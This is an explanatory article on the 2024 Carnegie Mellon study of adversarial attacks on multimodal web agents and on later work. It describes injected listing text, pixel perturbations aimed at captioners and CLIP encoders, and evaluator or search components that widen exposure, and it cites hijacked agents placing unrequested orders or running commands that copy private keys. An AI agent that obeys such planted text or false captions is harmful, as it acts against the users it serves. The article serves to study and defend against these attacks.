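# The 2024 Carnegie Mellon study of attacks on multimodal web agents: what failed to protect them

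## What the study tested and how it measured success

In 2024 six researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested whether a person who posts content on a website can hijack an AI agent that browses the site for someone else. In their opening example, a user asks the agent to put a pair of headphones in the cart, but the seller has altered the text or photograph in the listing. After reading the listing, the agent leaves a positive review before it does anything with the cart. Wu, Shah and colleagues report in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2024; LM stands for language model) that such attacks worked on every agent they tried, at rates of up to 67%.

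The study attacked multimodal web agents, which read a web page as text and as a screenshot, then click and type to carry out a user's request. In the strongest design that Koh, Lo and colleagues (2024) describe in *VisualWebArena*, a script first draws a numbered box around each clickable element on the page. The agent's language model receives this marked screenshot and a text list of the same elements, then responds with one action, such as clicking element 12, typing into a field, scrolling, or stopping with an answer. The browser carries out the action, the model receives the updated page, and the loop repeats until the model stops.

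The policy model picks the agent's actions, and the simplest agents contain nothing else. Many agents have other parts. A captioner describes each image on the page in words. Captions alone raised a text-only GPT-4 agent's success rate on Koh and colleagues' tasks from 7.25% to 12.75%. A reflexion agent has an evaluator, which judges a finished attempt against the user's goal and, if it rejects the attempt, writes advice for a second one. A tree search agent proposes several actions, uses a value function to score how promising each one is for the user's goal, and takes the one with the highest score. Designers add these parts to improve the agent's performance, but each part relies, directly or indirectly, on a page that strangers helped to write.

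Chen Henry Wu posted the first of the paper's three versions on 18 June 2024 as *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Agents*. It covered agents that had at most a captioner besides the policy model. A revision of 16 December 2024 added the reflexion and tree search agents, a general method for tracing an attack through an agent, and the present title. Wu and colleagues also presented the work at a workshop on open-world agents at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference. After a last revision on 4 February 2025, *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* appeared at ICLR 2025, another machine-learning conference. Wu's co-authors were Rishi Shah, Jing Yu Koh, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, Daniel Fried and Aditi Raghunathan. Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried had also helped build VisualWebArena, the set of test websites used throughout the study.

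### What the attacker controls

The attacker in the study is an ordinary user of the site, such as a seller with a listing or a forum member with a post. Wu and colleagues divide what the agent sees into an untrusted part, which is the attacker's own content, and a trusted part, which is everything else on the page, including other people's products and the site's layout. The attacker cannot change the trusted part, the user's request, the agent's prompts or the parameters of its models.

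The attacker can make only one change to the untrusted part. An attacker with text access can add one piece of text to the listing or post, while one with image access can alter one picture. No colour value of any pixel in that picture may shift by more than 16 steps out of 256, about 6% of the full range. Researchers who study adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that make a model err) commonly treat a shift of this size as imperceptible. The picture takes up less than 5% of the screenshot the agent receives, and the rest is unchanged.

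Wu and colleagues argue that image attacks deserve more attention because a doctored picture is hard to notice and easy to deny. A seller who slightly changes a product photo's colors leaves no obvious evidence, unlike one who writes instructions to AI agents in the product description.

These limits restrict what the attacker may change, but the attacker can still study any component whose parameters are public. That includes the captioners in the study, which are open-weight models that anyone can download. An attacker targeting the captioner therefore has complete knowledge of it, despite having no access to the running agent.

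Much other work on web agents assumes a more powerful attacker than this study does. In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) sort such attacks by who carries them out. Only the website's owner could carry out several of them, by inserting hidden page elements, showing pop-ups or altering every pixel on the screen. They attribute this study's attacks to a malicious user, along with those in WASP, a benchmark that plants instructions in forum posts and issue reports.

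An attacker in that weaker position can still manipulate commercial products. Choi's *Agent Data Injection* describes how one fake product review made three web agents, including Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Google's Antigravity, click buttons their users never intended them to click. When asked to summarise the reviews on a page, Claude for Chrome placed a one-click order for a product the user had not asked for. This attack also worked when Claude for Chrome used Claude Opus 4.8, a much later model than any in the 2024 study.

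### Building the 200 tasks

VisualWebArena consists of working copies of three kinds of website, which researchers run on their own machines. The classifieds site has 65,955 listings, the forum, modelled on Reddit, has 31,464 posts, and the shopping site has product pages from Amazon. Koh and colleagues wrote 910 tasks for these sites, such as finding the cheapest red car in a price range or adding a shirt like the one in a photograph to a wish list. All the tasks require the agent to look at pictures. The best agent they tested completed 16.4% of the tasks, while seven college students completed 88.7% of a sample of 230.

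Wu and colleagues turned this into VWA-Adv, a set of 200 attack tasks. For each one, they drew an original task and ran the best of Koh and colleagues' agents on it. If the agent failed, they discarded the task and drew another. If it succeeded, they randomly picked one image or piece of text that the agent had seen as the trigger, which the attacker would alter. They then used templates to write the attacker's goal, and made sure that its test for success differed from the test for the user's goal. They also moved the start of the task from the site's homepage to the page with the trigger, so that every agent they tested would see it.

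The attackers' goals come in two types. In the first, which Wu and colleagues call illusioning, the attacker misinforms the agent about an item, such as its colour, its price, the number of reviews, the mileage of a second-hand car or the seller's email address. The agent still tries to do what its user asked, but it works from false information. If the user wants the cheapest vehicle and the agent misreads a $3,500 one as costing $500, it will pick the wrong listing.

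Other goals are to misdirect the agent, the paper's term for getting it to do something the user did not request, as with the headphones. The templates include adding the item to the cart, upvoting a post, replacing a negative comment with a positive one, and offering a seller more money when the user asked to offer less. A misdirecting attack generally has to get an instruction to the policy model, whereas a misinforming attack can work with just a wrong description. Wrong descriptions seem to be more common. Liu and colleagues later collected 298 captions generated from the study's altered images, and both of their annotators found an explicit instruction in only 94.

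Wu and colleagues wrote a scoring function by hand for each task. It takes the final state of the website and the agent's answer, if there is one, and returns 1 if the attacker's goal was achieved and 0 if not. They built the functions from VisualWebArena components. Some are mechanical, such as checking whether a certain phrase appears on a certain page. Others use a model, for example to decide whether two answers mean the same thing or whether the shirt in a picture is green.

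Averaging these scores gives the attack success rate, the share of attacked tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The benign success rate is the share of tasks in which the agent meets the user's goal when nobody attacks. The two rates come from separate runs, and an agent can score high on both. If an agent does what both the user and the attacker want in one run, such as leaving the seller's review and then putting the headphones in the cart, the attack still counts as a success.

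Running whole tasks against commercial models costs money, and the June 2024 version of the paper compared that method with scoring agents step by step. The attack success rates differed by at most seven percentage points in eight of nine comparisons, and by twelve in the ninth. The choice of method makes little difference to the overall results.

In the June 2024 version, an agent that used GPT-4V and a captioner met the user's goal in 82% of the selected tasks. The best agent on the full VisualWebArena set also used GPT-4V with captions, but it succeeded in only 16.4% of tasks. Most of the gap must come from the filter, which removed tasks that such an agent could not do.

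The study's attack success rates therefore apply only when the agent has already reached the attacker's page and the task is one that a good agent of early 2024 could finish. A real shopper's agent might never open the tampered listing, or it might fail before doing anything useful for the shopper or the attacker. The 67% figure is not the probability that an ordinary shopping trip goes wrong.

The design is still defensible. The experiment doesn't test an attack if the agent never sees the trigger, and an agent that fails at most tasks may resist attacks only because it is incompetent. The study also has an opposite bias, toward understating the risk. Wu and colleagues adapted existing attacks to the agent setting, and they describe the resulting rates as a lower bound because a more inventive attacker could do better.

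The filter is now out of date, though. *WebChallenger* (2026) lists an agent with an open-weight model at 46.6% on VisualWebArena, nearly three times the best score of early 2024. The same procedure would now include many harder tasks, and the study offers no direct evidence of how well attacks work on them.

Starting every agent on a fixed page also makes the test less like a live site, where the same listing appears in different positions and beside different competitors, as Han, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*. They re-evaluated earlier image attacks, including this study's, on changing pages and counted a success only when the browser carried out the attacker's action. The attacks did much worse than in their original settings. Lenient scoring is probably not the main reason, since Wu and colleagues'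 scripts also score what happened on the site. The changing pages and the different agents seem likelier causes. The lower figures are not reassuring, because Han and colleagues also built an attack that allows for changing pages, and it succeeded most of the time.

### Tracing an attack through the agent

A single success rate for a whole agent does not show where the attack got through. To trace this, Wu and colleagues devised the Agent Robustness Evaluation framework, which represents an agent as a graph of boxes and arrows. One box stands for everything the agent observes on the website, one for the end of the run, and each of the others for a component. An arrow, or edge, between two components means that the second takes the first's output as its input. In the simplest agent, the page feeds the policy model, and the policy model's actions end the run. A captioner adds a box between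 the page and the policy model.

Each edge has a weight from 0 to 1 that measures how much of the attacker's influence passes along it. The definition starts with the adversarial influence of a single message, such as a caption. This influence, AdvIn(c), is the highest attack success rate that message c could cause by itself, whatever components are downstream, provided that nobody attacks those components as well. On VisualWebArena, AdvIn(c) is either 0 or 1 because Wu and colleagues assume that the same action on the same page always has the same result. A caption or an evaluator's advice gets 1 if a policy model that followed it perfectly would reach the attacker's goal. An action gets 1 if it leads to the attacker's goal, and an observation gets 1 if it comes from the untrusted part of the site.

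The weight of an edge e is the expected value of this influence:

λ(e) = E[AdvIn(c)], with c drawn from p(e)

Here p(e) is the distribution of messages on the edge after every upstream component, attacked or not, has run. The weight is the share of those messages that could achieve the attacker's goal if whatever comes next had no resistance to them.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose that in 80% of runs the captioner gives the policy model a caption that promotes the attacker's goal, and that the policy model follows half of these captions. The edge from the captioner to the policy model has a weight of 0.8, however many of the captions this policy model follows, because a different one might have followed them all. The edge leaving the policy model carries actions, and its weight is the share of these that could serve the attacker, 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the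 agent has no further components, 0.4 is also its attack success rate. The fall from 0.8 to 0.4 measures how much the policy model protects the agent.

A weight depends only on what lies upstream, so researchers can measure it once and reuse it when they attach something different downstream. However, a weight in the middle of the graph only sets an upper limit on the attack's influence further down. The 0.8 on the captions, for example, doesn't show whether the next policy model will follow a tenth of them or all of them.

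Some edges carry no message in some runs, and a missing message counts as 0. For example, if the evaluator in a reflexion agent accepts 40% of first attempts, those runs have no second attempt, so the edge from the page to the policy model in the second attempt can have a weight of at most 0.6.

The graph also shows why adding a component can either protect the agent or expose it further. A component can block hostile messages and so lower the weights after it if it takes no input from the attacker's content. If it reads the tampered listing, however, it gives the attacker a new edge of weight 1 into the agent. Wu and colleagues observed both effects with evaluators and with value functions.

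## Hijacking an agent through one image or one text

An agent without an evaluator or a value function does whatever its policy model chooses, so an attacker needs to mislead only that model. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Agents* (Wu, Koh and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to do this with an altered image, and later versions of the paper added a text attack. Against an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, the injected text succeeded in 40% of tasks, an image aimed at the captioner in 31%, and an image aimed at GPT-4o's own vision in 10%.

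### How the attacks work

Text injection is the simplest attack. The attacker words a passage in the listing or post so that the policy model will treat it as an instruction. This requires no knowledge of any model's parameters.

The captioner attack needs the captioner's public parameters but no access to the policy model. Let x be the original picture, δ the change to its pixels and z the caption that the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the change that makes the captioner most likely to output z:

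maximise log π_cap(z | x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here π_cap(z | x + δ) is the probability that the captioner gives to caption z when it receives the altered picture. The condition keeps every colour value within 16 steps of its original, the limit set in the study. Because the captioner's parameters are public, the attacker can calculate how each pixel affects this probability and adjust the picture gradually. The target text doesn't have to resemble a caption. Wu and colleagues got the captioner to output whole paragraphs of instructions to the agent, in several cases word for word.

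The CLIP attack is for agents whose policy model looks at the page directly and whose parameters are secret. CLIP models are public models with two encoders, one for images and one for text. The encoders turn a picture and a description into vectors (lists of numbers) that point in similar directions when the two match. The attacker moves the picture's vector towards a false description y⁺ and away from the true one y⁻:

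maximise Σᵢ [cos(Iᵢ(x + δ), Tᵢ(y⁺)) − cos(Iᵢ(x + δ), Tᵢ(y⁻))], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Iᵢ and Tᵢ are the image and text encoders of the i-th CLIP model, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is higher the more closely they align. The formula does not include GPT-4o, so the attack assumes that a closed model's vision resembles CLIP's closely enough to make the same mistake. The attacker still needs ordinary customer access to closed models, because Wu and colleagues used those models' descriptions to choose among candidate images.

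An image altered to mislead several CLIP models at once is more likely to mislead an unknown model too. When GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, described pictures prepared on four CLIP models together, it gave the attacker's version of colours, objects and other visual details in 71% of cases. For pictures prepared on just one of the four, the rate was between 9% and 31%.

### Why the CLIP attack is weak on a whole page

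That 71% is far above the 10% that the CLIP attack achieved against the GPT-4o agent. Part of the gap comes from the choice of goals, because across all kinds of goal GPT-4V gave the attacker's description for 58% of the pictures. GPT-4V also received each picture by itself in those tests. As an agent without captions, it had to find the same picture inside a screenshot, and the attack misinformed it in only 21% of tasks.

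To find out how the page affected the results, Wu and colleagues built an artificial test. They put one altered picture and three ordinary ones on a blank background and asked the model to select the first picture that fitted the attacker's description. They varied the size of the pictures relative to the screenshot and whether the model also received text about the original picture.

The attack worked more often when the picture was larger and when the text was left out. With pictures a sixteenth as wide as the screenshot, it worked 29% of the time without the text and 13% with it. With pictures half as wide, it worked 55% and 38% of the time. The pages in VWA-Adv are closer to the end of this range that is harder for the attacker. The altered picture fills less than 5% of the screenshot, and a listing usually has a title and a description that contradict the false impression the picture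 gives. A phone app with large pictures and few words would be easier to attack.

### Why the captioner attack is strong

The captioner attack avoids both problems, since the false information reaches the policy model as text and the size of the picture no longer matters. In the GPT-4o runs, 92% of the captions carried the attacker's text (an edge weight of 0.92), and the attack succeeded in 31% of tasks, so GPT-4o acted on about a third of the false captions it received. At that rate, the attack would have succeeded in about 34% of tasks even if every caption had carried the attacker's text, still less than the 40% for text placed directly in the listing.

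False captions misled GPT-4V far more often than the altered pictures did on their own. In the June 2024 version of the study, Wu and colleagues showed GPT-4V only the altered pictures and asked for a description. It described them accurately in 95% of cases and never produced the attacker's caption. When it ran as an agent, with the false caption beside the screenshot, the attack misinformed it in 75% of tasks.

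Wu and colleagues conclude that such models rely on text even when they could notice that the picture contradicts it. The experiment only partly supports this, because GPT-4V saw the picture alone in one case and as a small part of a crowded screenshot in the other. In the tests, 70% of the pages had more than ten pictures. If a thumbnail is too small to make out, relying on the caption is sensible. A fairer test would have asked GPT-4V to describe the altered picture as it appeared in the screenshot.

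With no attack, captions raised GPT-4V's success rate on the selected tasks from 60% to 82%, mostly by helping on pages full of low-resolution pictures. But the captioner was also the easiest part of the agent to attack. Developers choose small open-weight captioners because calling a large commercial model for every picture is slow and expensive, and open weights give the attacker the access this attack needs. Removing the captioner stops the attack, but it loses the 22-point gain in success rate and leaves the agent exposed to the CLIP attack.

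An attacker who prepares a picture in advance can't know what a shopper will ask for. To see whether this matters, Wu and colleagues reran successful captioner attacks on the same page with a different user request. Depending on the policy model, 67% to 87% succeeded again. For successful CLIP attacks, the rate was 56% to 70%. These rates apply only to pictures that had already worked once, but an attacker can test several pictures and post the best one.

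### Where the 67% comes from

The study's headline attack success rate of up to 67% comes from the captioner attack on GPT-4V with an open-weight captioner. All results for agents that check their work or search before acting use GPT-4o, and their highest attack success rates were 36% for the reflexion agent and 38% for the tree search agent.

The June 2024 version has different figures for the same attack because it reports results separately for the attacker's two kinds of goal. All four agents below had a captioner.

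| Policy model | Misinforming goals | Misdirecting goals | Benign success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 75% | 57% | 82% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 58% | 45% | 61% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 28% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 11% | 74% |

The later version gives a single rate for each model, 67% for GPT-4V and 31% for GPT-4o. The fall from 75% to 67% for GPT-4V seems to come from combining the rates for two types of goal, not from a weaker attack. If 55% of the tasks had misinforming goals and 45% had misdirecting goals, the combined rate would be 0.55 × 75 + 0.45 × 57, or about 67%, for GPT-4V, and 0.55 × 48 + 0.45 × 11, or about 31%, for GPT-4o.

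The same split fits the CLIP attack, which the June version scored only on misinforming goals. In that version, the attack succeeded in 18% of tasks against GPT-4o and 34% against an agent that writes its own captions. If every misdirecting attempt counts as a failure, these rates fall to 10% and 19%, which match the later figures. One assumed split reproduces four published numbers, so pooling almost certainly explains the change.

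Pooling also hides the largest difference between the two OpenAI models. Attempts to misdirect the agent succeeded in more than half of tasks with GPT-4V but only about one in nine with GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues suggest that this could come from training GPT-4o to rank instructions by their source. That would explain its resistance to captions that give orders. It less naturally explains why success on misinforming goals fell from 75% to 48%, because a caption that gives the wrong colour contains no order to refuse. Some of the misinforming captions did tell the model to disregard other text on the page, so the training may have helped there as well. The experiment can't separate these effects, and GPT-4o differs from GPT-4V in many other ways.

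### Re-testing the 2024 method on other agents

The most direct re-test appeared in October 2026. Han and colleagues ran the 2024 attack, which they call VWA-Adv, on four agent set-ups and 2,250 tasks. Two were the general web agents SeeAct and WebVoyager, run on 13 public websites, and two were versions of the VisualWebArena agent, run on its test shop. The attacker always aimed to make the browser click on the attacker's item in a task where the agent had picked another item without the attack.

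By that standard, the VWA-Adv method succeeded in 8.9% and 9.3% of tasks on the VisualWebArena agents, 14.5% on SeeAct and 15.6% on WebVoyager. Han and colleagues had used the same page layouts when preparing the pictures. On new layouts, which they tried only with SeeAct, the method succeeded in 0% to 5.5% of tasks, depending on the policy model and the type of website.

Their own attack, WebMirage, averaged 91.9% on the familiar layouts with the same limit on pixel changes. It differs from the 2024 method in what it optimises. During preparation it rebuilds the page many times, with the altered picture in different positions and beside different competitors. It updates the target each time, because an item labelled 3 on one version of the page may be 7 on the next. Finally, it analyses the agent's code to find which words of the model's reply determine the click, and ignores the rest. Without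 this last step, WebMirage averaged 70.4%, still much higher than the older method.

WebMirage also worked on unseen layouts. Its success rate with SeeAct ranged from 60.9% to 95.1%, with the lowest rates on a babysitting site with small photos. In full runs, the agent usually completed the purchase or booking after choosing the attacker's item.

The low scores in the re-test are weaker evidence against the 2024 results than they appear, because Han and colleagues had to adapt the older attack. SeeAct and WebVoyager lack the captioner that made the original attack effective, so the adapted version targeted the explanation that the policy model writes before it acts. The VisualWebArena agents did have a captioner, but their policy model was CogVLM, an open-weight model that may follow instructions in captions less readily than GPT-4V did. Changing pages can't explain the low scores on familiar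 layouts, so these differences between the agents probably matter a good deal. The re-test shows that the 2024 method carries over poorly to other agents and to new pages. It did not include GPT-4V or GPT-4o, so the 67% and 31% figures still stand for the agents that Wu and colleagues tested.

The 91.9% figure comes from tests on six open-weight policy models, and WebMirage needs access to the policy model's own parameters, which the 2024 attacks never had. Pictures prepared on one model still worked on its close relatives, such as a newer version, in 81.2% to 93.5% of cases, but on models from a different family they worked in only 4.5% to 23.8%. Picture size mattered here too. In a separate test, average success rose from 62.8% when the picture filled 2% of the screenshot to 97.4% when it filled 10%.

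The measured success rate of such attacks depends heavily on whether a study counts the model's output or what the agent actually does. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used altered pictures to make agents on open models run harmful commands on a computer, such as copying a private key or stopping a service. The model's output contained the attacker's command in 84.5% of cases. The agent's software recognised it as an action in 47.0%, and the command had its intended effect in 20.3%, about a quarter as often as it appeared in the output.

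### Image attacks on closed models

The original CLIP attack was meant for closed models, but later evidence suggests that it transfers poorly. In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, Seip and Hein (2026) re-tested it on four open-weight models in a mock shop where the agent had to choose one of five products. The agents picked the target product 20.7% of the time with unaltered photos, which is about chance, and 19.7% of the time with the CLIP attack. The test allowed only half as much pixel change as the 2024 study, which puts the older attack at a disadvantage. But under the same limit, Seip and Hein reached 83.7% with their own attack, which uses a model's parameters to concentrate its internal attention on the altered picture.

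Seip and Hein then prepared pictures on three open-weight models and tried them on two closed ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The agents' choices stayed within a few points of the rate for unaltered photos. Both closed models are small and inexpensive, so the result doesn't show how the largest closed models of 2026 would respond. It also covers only pictures prepared without any access to the target model. Companies that build agents on open-weight models have more reason to worry, because the attack worked almost as well on three of the four fine-tuned versions tested.

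Malicious image patches, a 2025 attack on agents that operate a whole computer, also depend on the model they were prepared for. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) altered part of a desktop background or a social media picture so that the agent would output a complete harmful program. They used the parameters of Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision models, and their patches covered about a seventh of the screen, far more than the picture in a VWA-Adv task. A patch prepared on one screen never worked on a new one, but patches prepared on many screens and requests worked every time on new ones, provided the model always chose its most probable output. A patch prepared on three Llama models together still failed on a fourth from the same family.

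Attacks that use visible text depend less on the model. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025) designed pop-ups that most people would ignore and showed them to agents running on five closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The agents clicked on them in 86% of steps on average. On 72 VisualWebArena tasks that Wu and colleagues had selected, the rate for GPT-4o was 62.1%.

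This higher rate isn't directly comparable to the 40% for injected text, because Zhang and colleagues counted clicks per step, while the 2024 study counted whole tasks in which the attacker reached a goal. Zhang's attacker also had more power, with an advertising slot or the ability to insert code into the page. By default the pop-up repeated the user's own request, which a seller would not normally know. When the attacker had to guess the request from the page, GPT-4o's rate fell to 8.0%, and with a generic virus warning it fell to 1.1%. Even so, text attacks have kept working on much newer closed models, as Choi's fake product review did on Claude Opus 4.8.

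## Agents that check their work or search before acting

Wu and colleagues also tested whether an evaluator or a value function protects an agent. The captioner attack had hijacked the GPT-4o agent with a captioner in 31% of tasks. Adding either component lowered that rate when the component received true captions and raised it when the component received the attacker's.

| Parts that received the false caption | Reflexion agent | Tree search agent |
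|---|---|---|
| Policy model only | 25% | 26% |
| Policy model and added component | 36% | 38% |
| Added component only | 8% | 8% |

### The reflexion agent

Wu and colleagues limited the reflexion agent to two attempts per task. An attack can therefore succeed if the evaluator accepts a hijacked first attempt, or if it rejects the first attempt and the second is hijacked.

When only the policy model received the false caption, the attack hijacked the first attempt on 31% of tasks. The evaluator accepted the hijacked attempt on 18% of tasks and rejected it on the other 13%. The policy model still had the false caption when it tried again, so hijacked second attempts added 7%, bringing the attack's total success rate to 25%.

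When the evaluator also received the false caption, it accepted hijacked first attempts in 21% of tasks. The total was 36%, so second attempts must have supplied the other 15%. Second attempts account for most of the rise from 25% to 36%, adding 8 points, while wrongly accepted first attempts added 3.

Part of the reason is that a misled evaluator can write advice that serves the attacker. Suppose a user wants the newest blue motorcycle, and a false caption describes an orange dirt bike as blue and the latest listing. If the policy model correctly picks another bike, the evaluator rejects the attempt and recommends the dirt bike. Wu and colleagues found such advice in 6% of runs when both the policy model and the evaluator had false captions, and in none when the evaluator had true ones.

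Even if the policy model had followed all of that advice, the advice would explain only 6 of the 8 extra points. The other 2 points amount to about four tasks and could be noise. They could also come from attempts at the user's real task that the evaluator rejected without giving hostile advice, since each retry is another chance for the false caption to mislead the policy model.

When only the evaluator received a false caption, it gave hostile advice in 9% of runs and the attack succeeded in 8%. The policy model seems to have followed nearly all of this advice, although it acted on only about a third of the false captions it received directly. It may give more weight to an evaluator's advice than to a caption. But these were also the cases in which the false caption had already misled one model, so it was more likely to mislead another.

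### The tree search agent

The tree search agent considers up to three actions at each step and looks one step ahead. When the value function had true captions, it tended to give higher scores to actions that served the user, and the attack success rate fell from 31% to 26%. When the policy model and the value function both had false captions, the policy model proposed hostile actions more often and the value function scored them highly, which raised the rate to 38%.

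The 8% for an attack on the value function alone is more surprising, because the policy model received true captions and so was unlikely to favour the attacker. Without search, the agent would have taken the policy model's first choice. Search adds less likely actions to the options, and one of these may be what the attacker wants, such as opening the attacker's listing. A misled value function can then lead the agent to choose it. Wu and colleagues conclude that more exploration gives an attacker more opportunities to exploit the agent.

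The reasoning is sound, but the experiment doesn't measure how the risk grows with exploration, because the number of options was always three. The same search made the agent safer when the value function had true captions, so extra options are a problem mainly when the attacker can influence the choice between them.

### What "attacked" and "clean" meant

Wu and colleagues gave a component a false caption to simulate an attack on it, and a true caption to simulate a clean component. In an ordinary agent, a single captioner would probably serve every component, so one altered picture would mislead them all. The 36% and 38% figures describe that case. To get the 25% and 26% figures, a developer would have to give the evaluator or value function a separate source of information that the attacker can't reach.

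In the joint attack, the evaluator received the caption meant for the policy model, so the attacker did nothing new, although the paper presents the attacker as adapting to the evaluator. A caption written for the evaluator might work better, for example by stating what a successful attempt looks like. The experiment may therefore understate the danger of adding a component.

### How strong the evidence is

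The rise from 31% to 36% is a relative increase of 16%, and the rise from 31% to 38% is a relative increase of 23%. The fall from 31% to 25% is a relative decrease of 19%. The paper's abstract and introduction give different figures. The abstract reports increases of 15% for the reflexion agent and 20% for the tree search agent, while the introduction reports a 20% increase for the reflexion agent and a 23% decrease with a clean evaluator. Rounding can't explain two different values for the same increase, so the percentages in the table above are safer to rely on.

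The larger problem is the size of the sample. Wu and colleagues give no error bars or repeated runs for these comparisons. If they used all 200 tasks, and if the two sets of results were independent, the standard error of the difference between 31% and 36% would be:

√(0.31 × 0.69 / 200 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 200) ≈ 0.047

The standard error is 4.7 percentage points, almost as large as the 5-point difference. The 7-point difference for tree search is about one and a half standard errors. Neither difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

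This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because the agents faced the same tasks. A paired test counts only the tasks where the outcome changed. With the evaluator, the attacker had a net gain of about 10 tasks. That would be significant at the 5% level if the attacker gained 18 tasks and lost 8, but not if the attacker gained 19 and lost 9. Even with false captions, the evaluator rejected about 20 hijacked first attempts, so the attacker could have lost anywhere from none to 20 of those tasks. With tree search, the net gain was about 14 tasks, which would be significant with up to 18 losses. Only the task-by-task results could show whether either gain was significant.

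The differences between true and false captions, 11 points for the reflexion agent and 12 for the tree search agent, are each about two and a half standard errors, even without pairing. The study therefore gives good evidence that an added component protects less when it reads the attacker's content. Its evidence that such a component is worse than none is weaker. Both agents moved in that direction, but they share the same 31% baseline, so their results are not independent.

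### Extra components are different from longer reasoning

In the December 2024 abstract, Wu and colleagues wrote that new components could harm robustness. In the February 2025 revision, they kept the same data but changed "new components" to "inference-time compute", meaning extra computation while a model is answering or acting.

The study tested agents that use extra computation for evaluators and search, but not models that use it to reason for longer before answering. Unlike longer reasoning inside the policy model, an evaluator or a value function gives the attacker's content another route into the agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) conflates the two when it describes the result as evidence that more reasoning steps make an agent less robust.

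The most direct evidence on longer reasoning comes from OpenAI, and much of it suggests that longer reasoning does help models resist attacks. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how long the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini worked on a problem before answering, without training them against the attacks. In many of the tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer.

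In one test, the model received a factual question and a web page that contained both the answer and planted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED" instead. More reasoning reduced the attack success rate to zero in most settings. The outcome was similar when the model received a series of web results and the last one contained the instructions. These results are encouraging for defense against planted instructions, but the model only had to answer a question and never clicked on anything. The attacker also did not change the facts on the page, whereas many attacks in the 2024 study worked by supplying false ones.

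Zaremba and colleagues found several exceptions:

- Longer reasoning gave little protection against requests for harmful information when the rules were ambiguous. The attacker could usually find a wording that the rules didn't clearly forbid.
- Some prompts made the models reason less, which left them easier to attack. This worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.
- At most settings, the runs with unusually long reasoning had a higher attack success rate than typical runs. The models sometimes got stuck in unproductive loops, which an attacker might learn to cause.
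- Longer reasoning helped with altered images, but it didn't bring the attack success rate close to zero.

These results don't contradict the figures for the reflexion and tree search agents, because OpenAI gave one model more time to reason and didn't add other components that read the page. However, they conflict with the February 2025 abstract if "inference-time compute" there includes longer reasoning.

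### When longer reasoning helps and when it doesn't

In July 2025 a second group, Wu, Xiang and colleagues, reported in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that longer reasoning had a similar benefit in smaller open-weight models, but that the benefit could reverse. They controlled the length of reasoning by cutting it off at a limit or by adding the word "Wait" to make the model continue, and they told the models to ignore instructions inside the data. When they raised the limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens (word fragments), the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%.

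They then counted a failure whenever the malicious content appeared in the reasoning itself, even if the final answer was safe. On this measure longer reasoning made the models less robust. For one 14-billion-parameter model, robustness fell from about 90% to below 20%. The argument is that every extra token is another chance for something harmful to appear. If each token carries a risk of at least p, the chance of at least one harmful token in L tokens is at least:

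1 − (1 − p)^L

With an invented risk of one in 10,000 per token, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

The reversal matters most when an attacker can read the reasoning, which might reveal a secret such as a password. Wu, Xiang and colleagues point out that it matters less for prompt injection, where the attacker usually cares about what the model finally does. A web agent does no harm by considering a hostile instruction if it then rejects it.

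That changes if the model can act while it is still reasoning. Wu, Xiang and colleagues simulated this by letting models write calls to outside software within their reasoning. For one model, robustness fell from 100% to about 87% as the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. This result is their closest to the 2024 finding, because the extra computation gave the attacker more chances to trigger an action. They did not test methods that generate several answers and choose between them, which would have been closer to tree search.

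A third study, *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), offers an explanation for the poor results on images. It notes that a version of o1 that could read images still misclassified 39% of a set of altered pictures at the highest level of reasoning, down from 46%. The limit on pixel changes was almost the same as in the 2024 study. McDonald and colleagues propose that extra computation helps more when a model's training data resembles the attacked data, since a model that can't make sense of an altered picture has little to reason about.

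To test this, they compared image-reading models with different amounts of training on altered pictures. Step-by-step reasoning raised the most heavily trained model's accuracy on the altered set from 62% to 73%. A similar model without such training improved from 38% to 44.5%, which wasn't statistically significant. Greater size didn't make up for the lack of training, as a 90-billion-parameter model went from 27% to 27.5%. The results fit the hypothesis, but McDonald and colleagues tested models that answered questions about pictures, not web agents. For an agent with a captioner, the hypothesis suggests training the captioner to withstand altered pictures before using more computation to process them.

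### Newer tests on agents

Tests from 2026 show that longer reasoning doesn't reliably protect agents from text attacks. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with reasoning switched on and off as they used tools for tasks such as banking and email. Reasoning lowered the attack success rate for Alibaba's Qwen3 models but raised it for a version of Llama 3.1 and for Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) reports that switching on reasoning in another Alibaba model, Qwen-Flash, raised the rate in nearly all scenarios. For one type of attack on banking tasks, the rate rose from 33% to 66%. This may be because reasoning made the model better at carrying out complicated planted instructions without making it better at recognising them.

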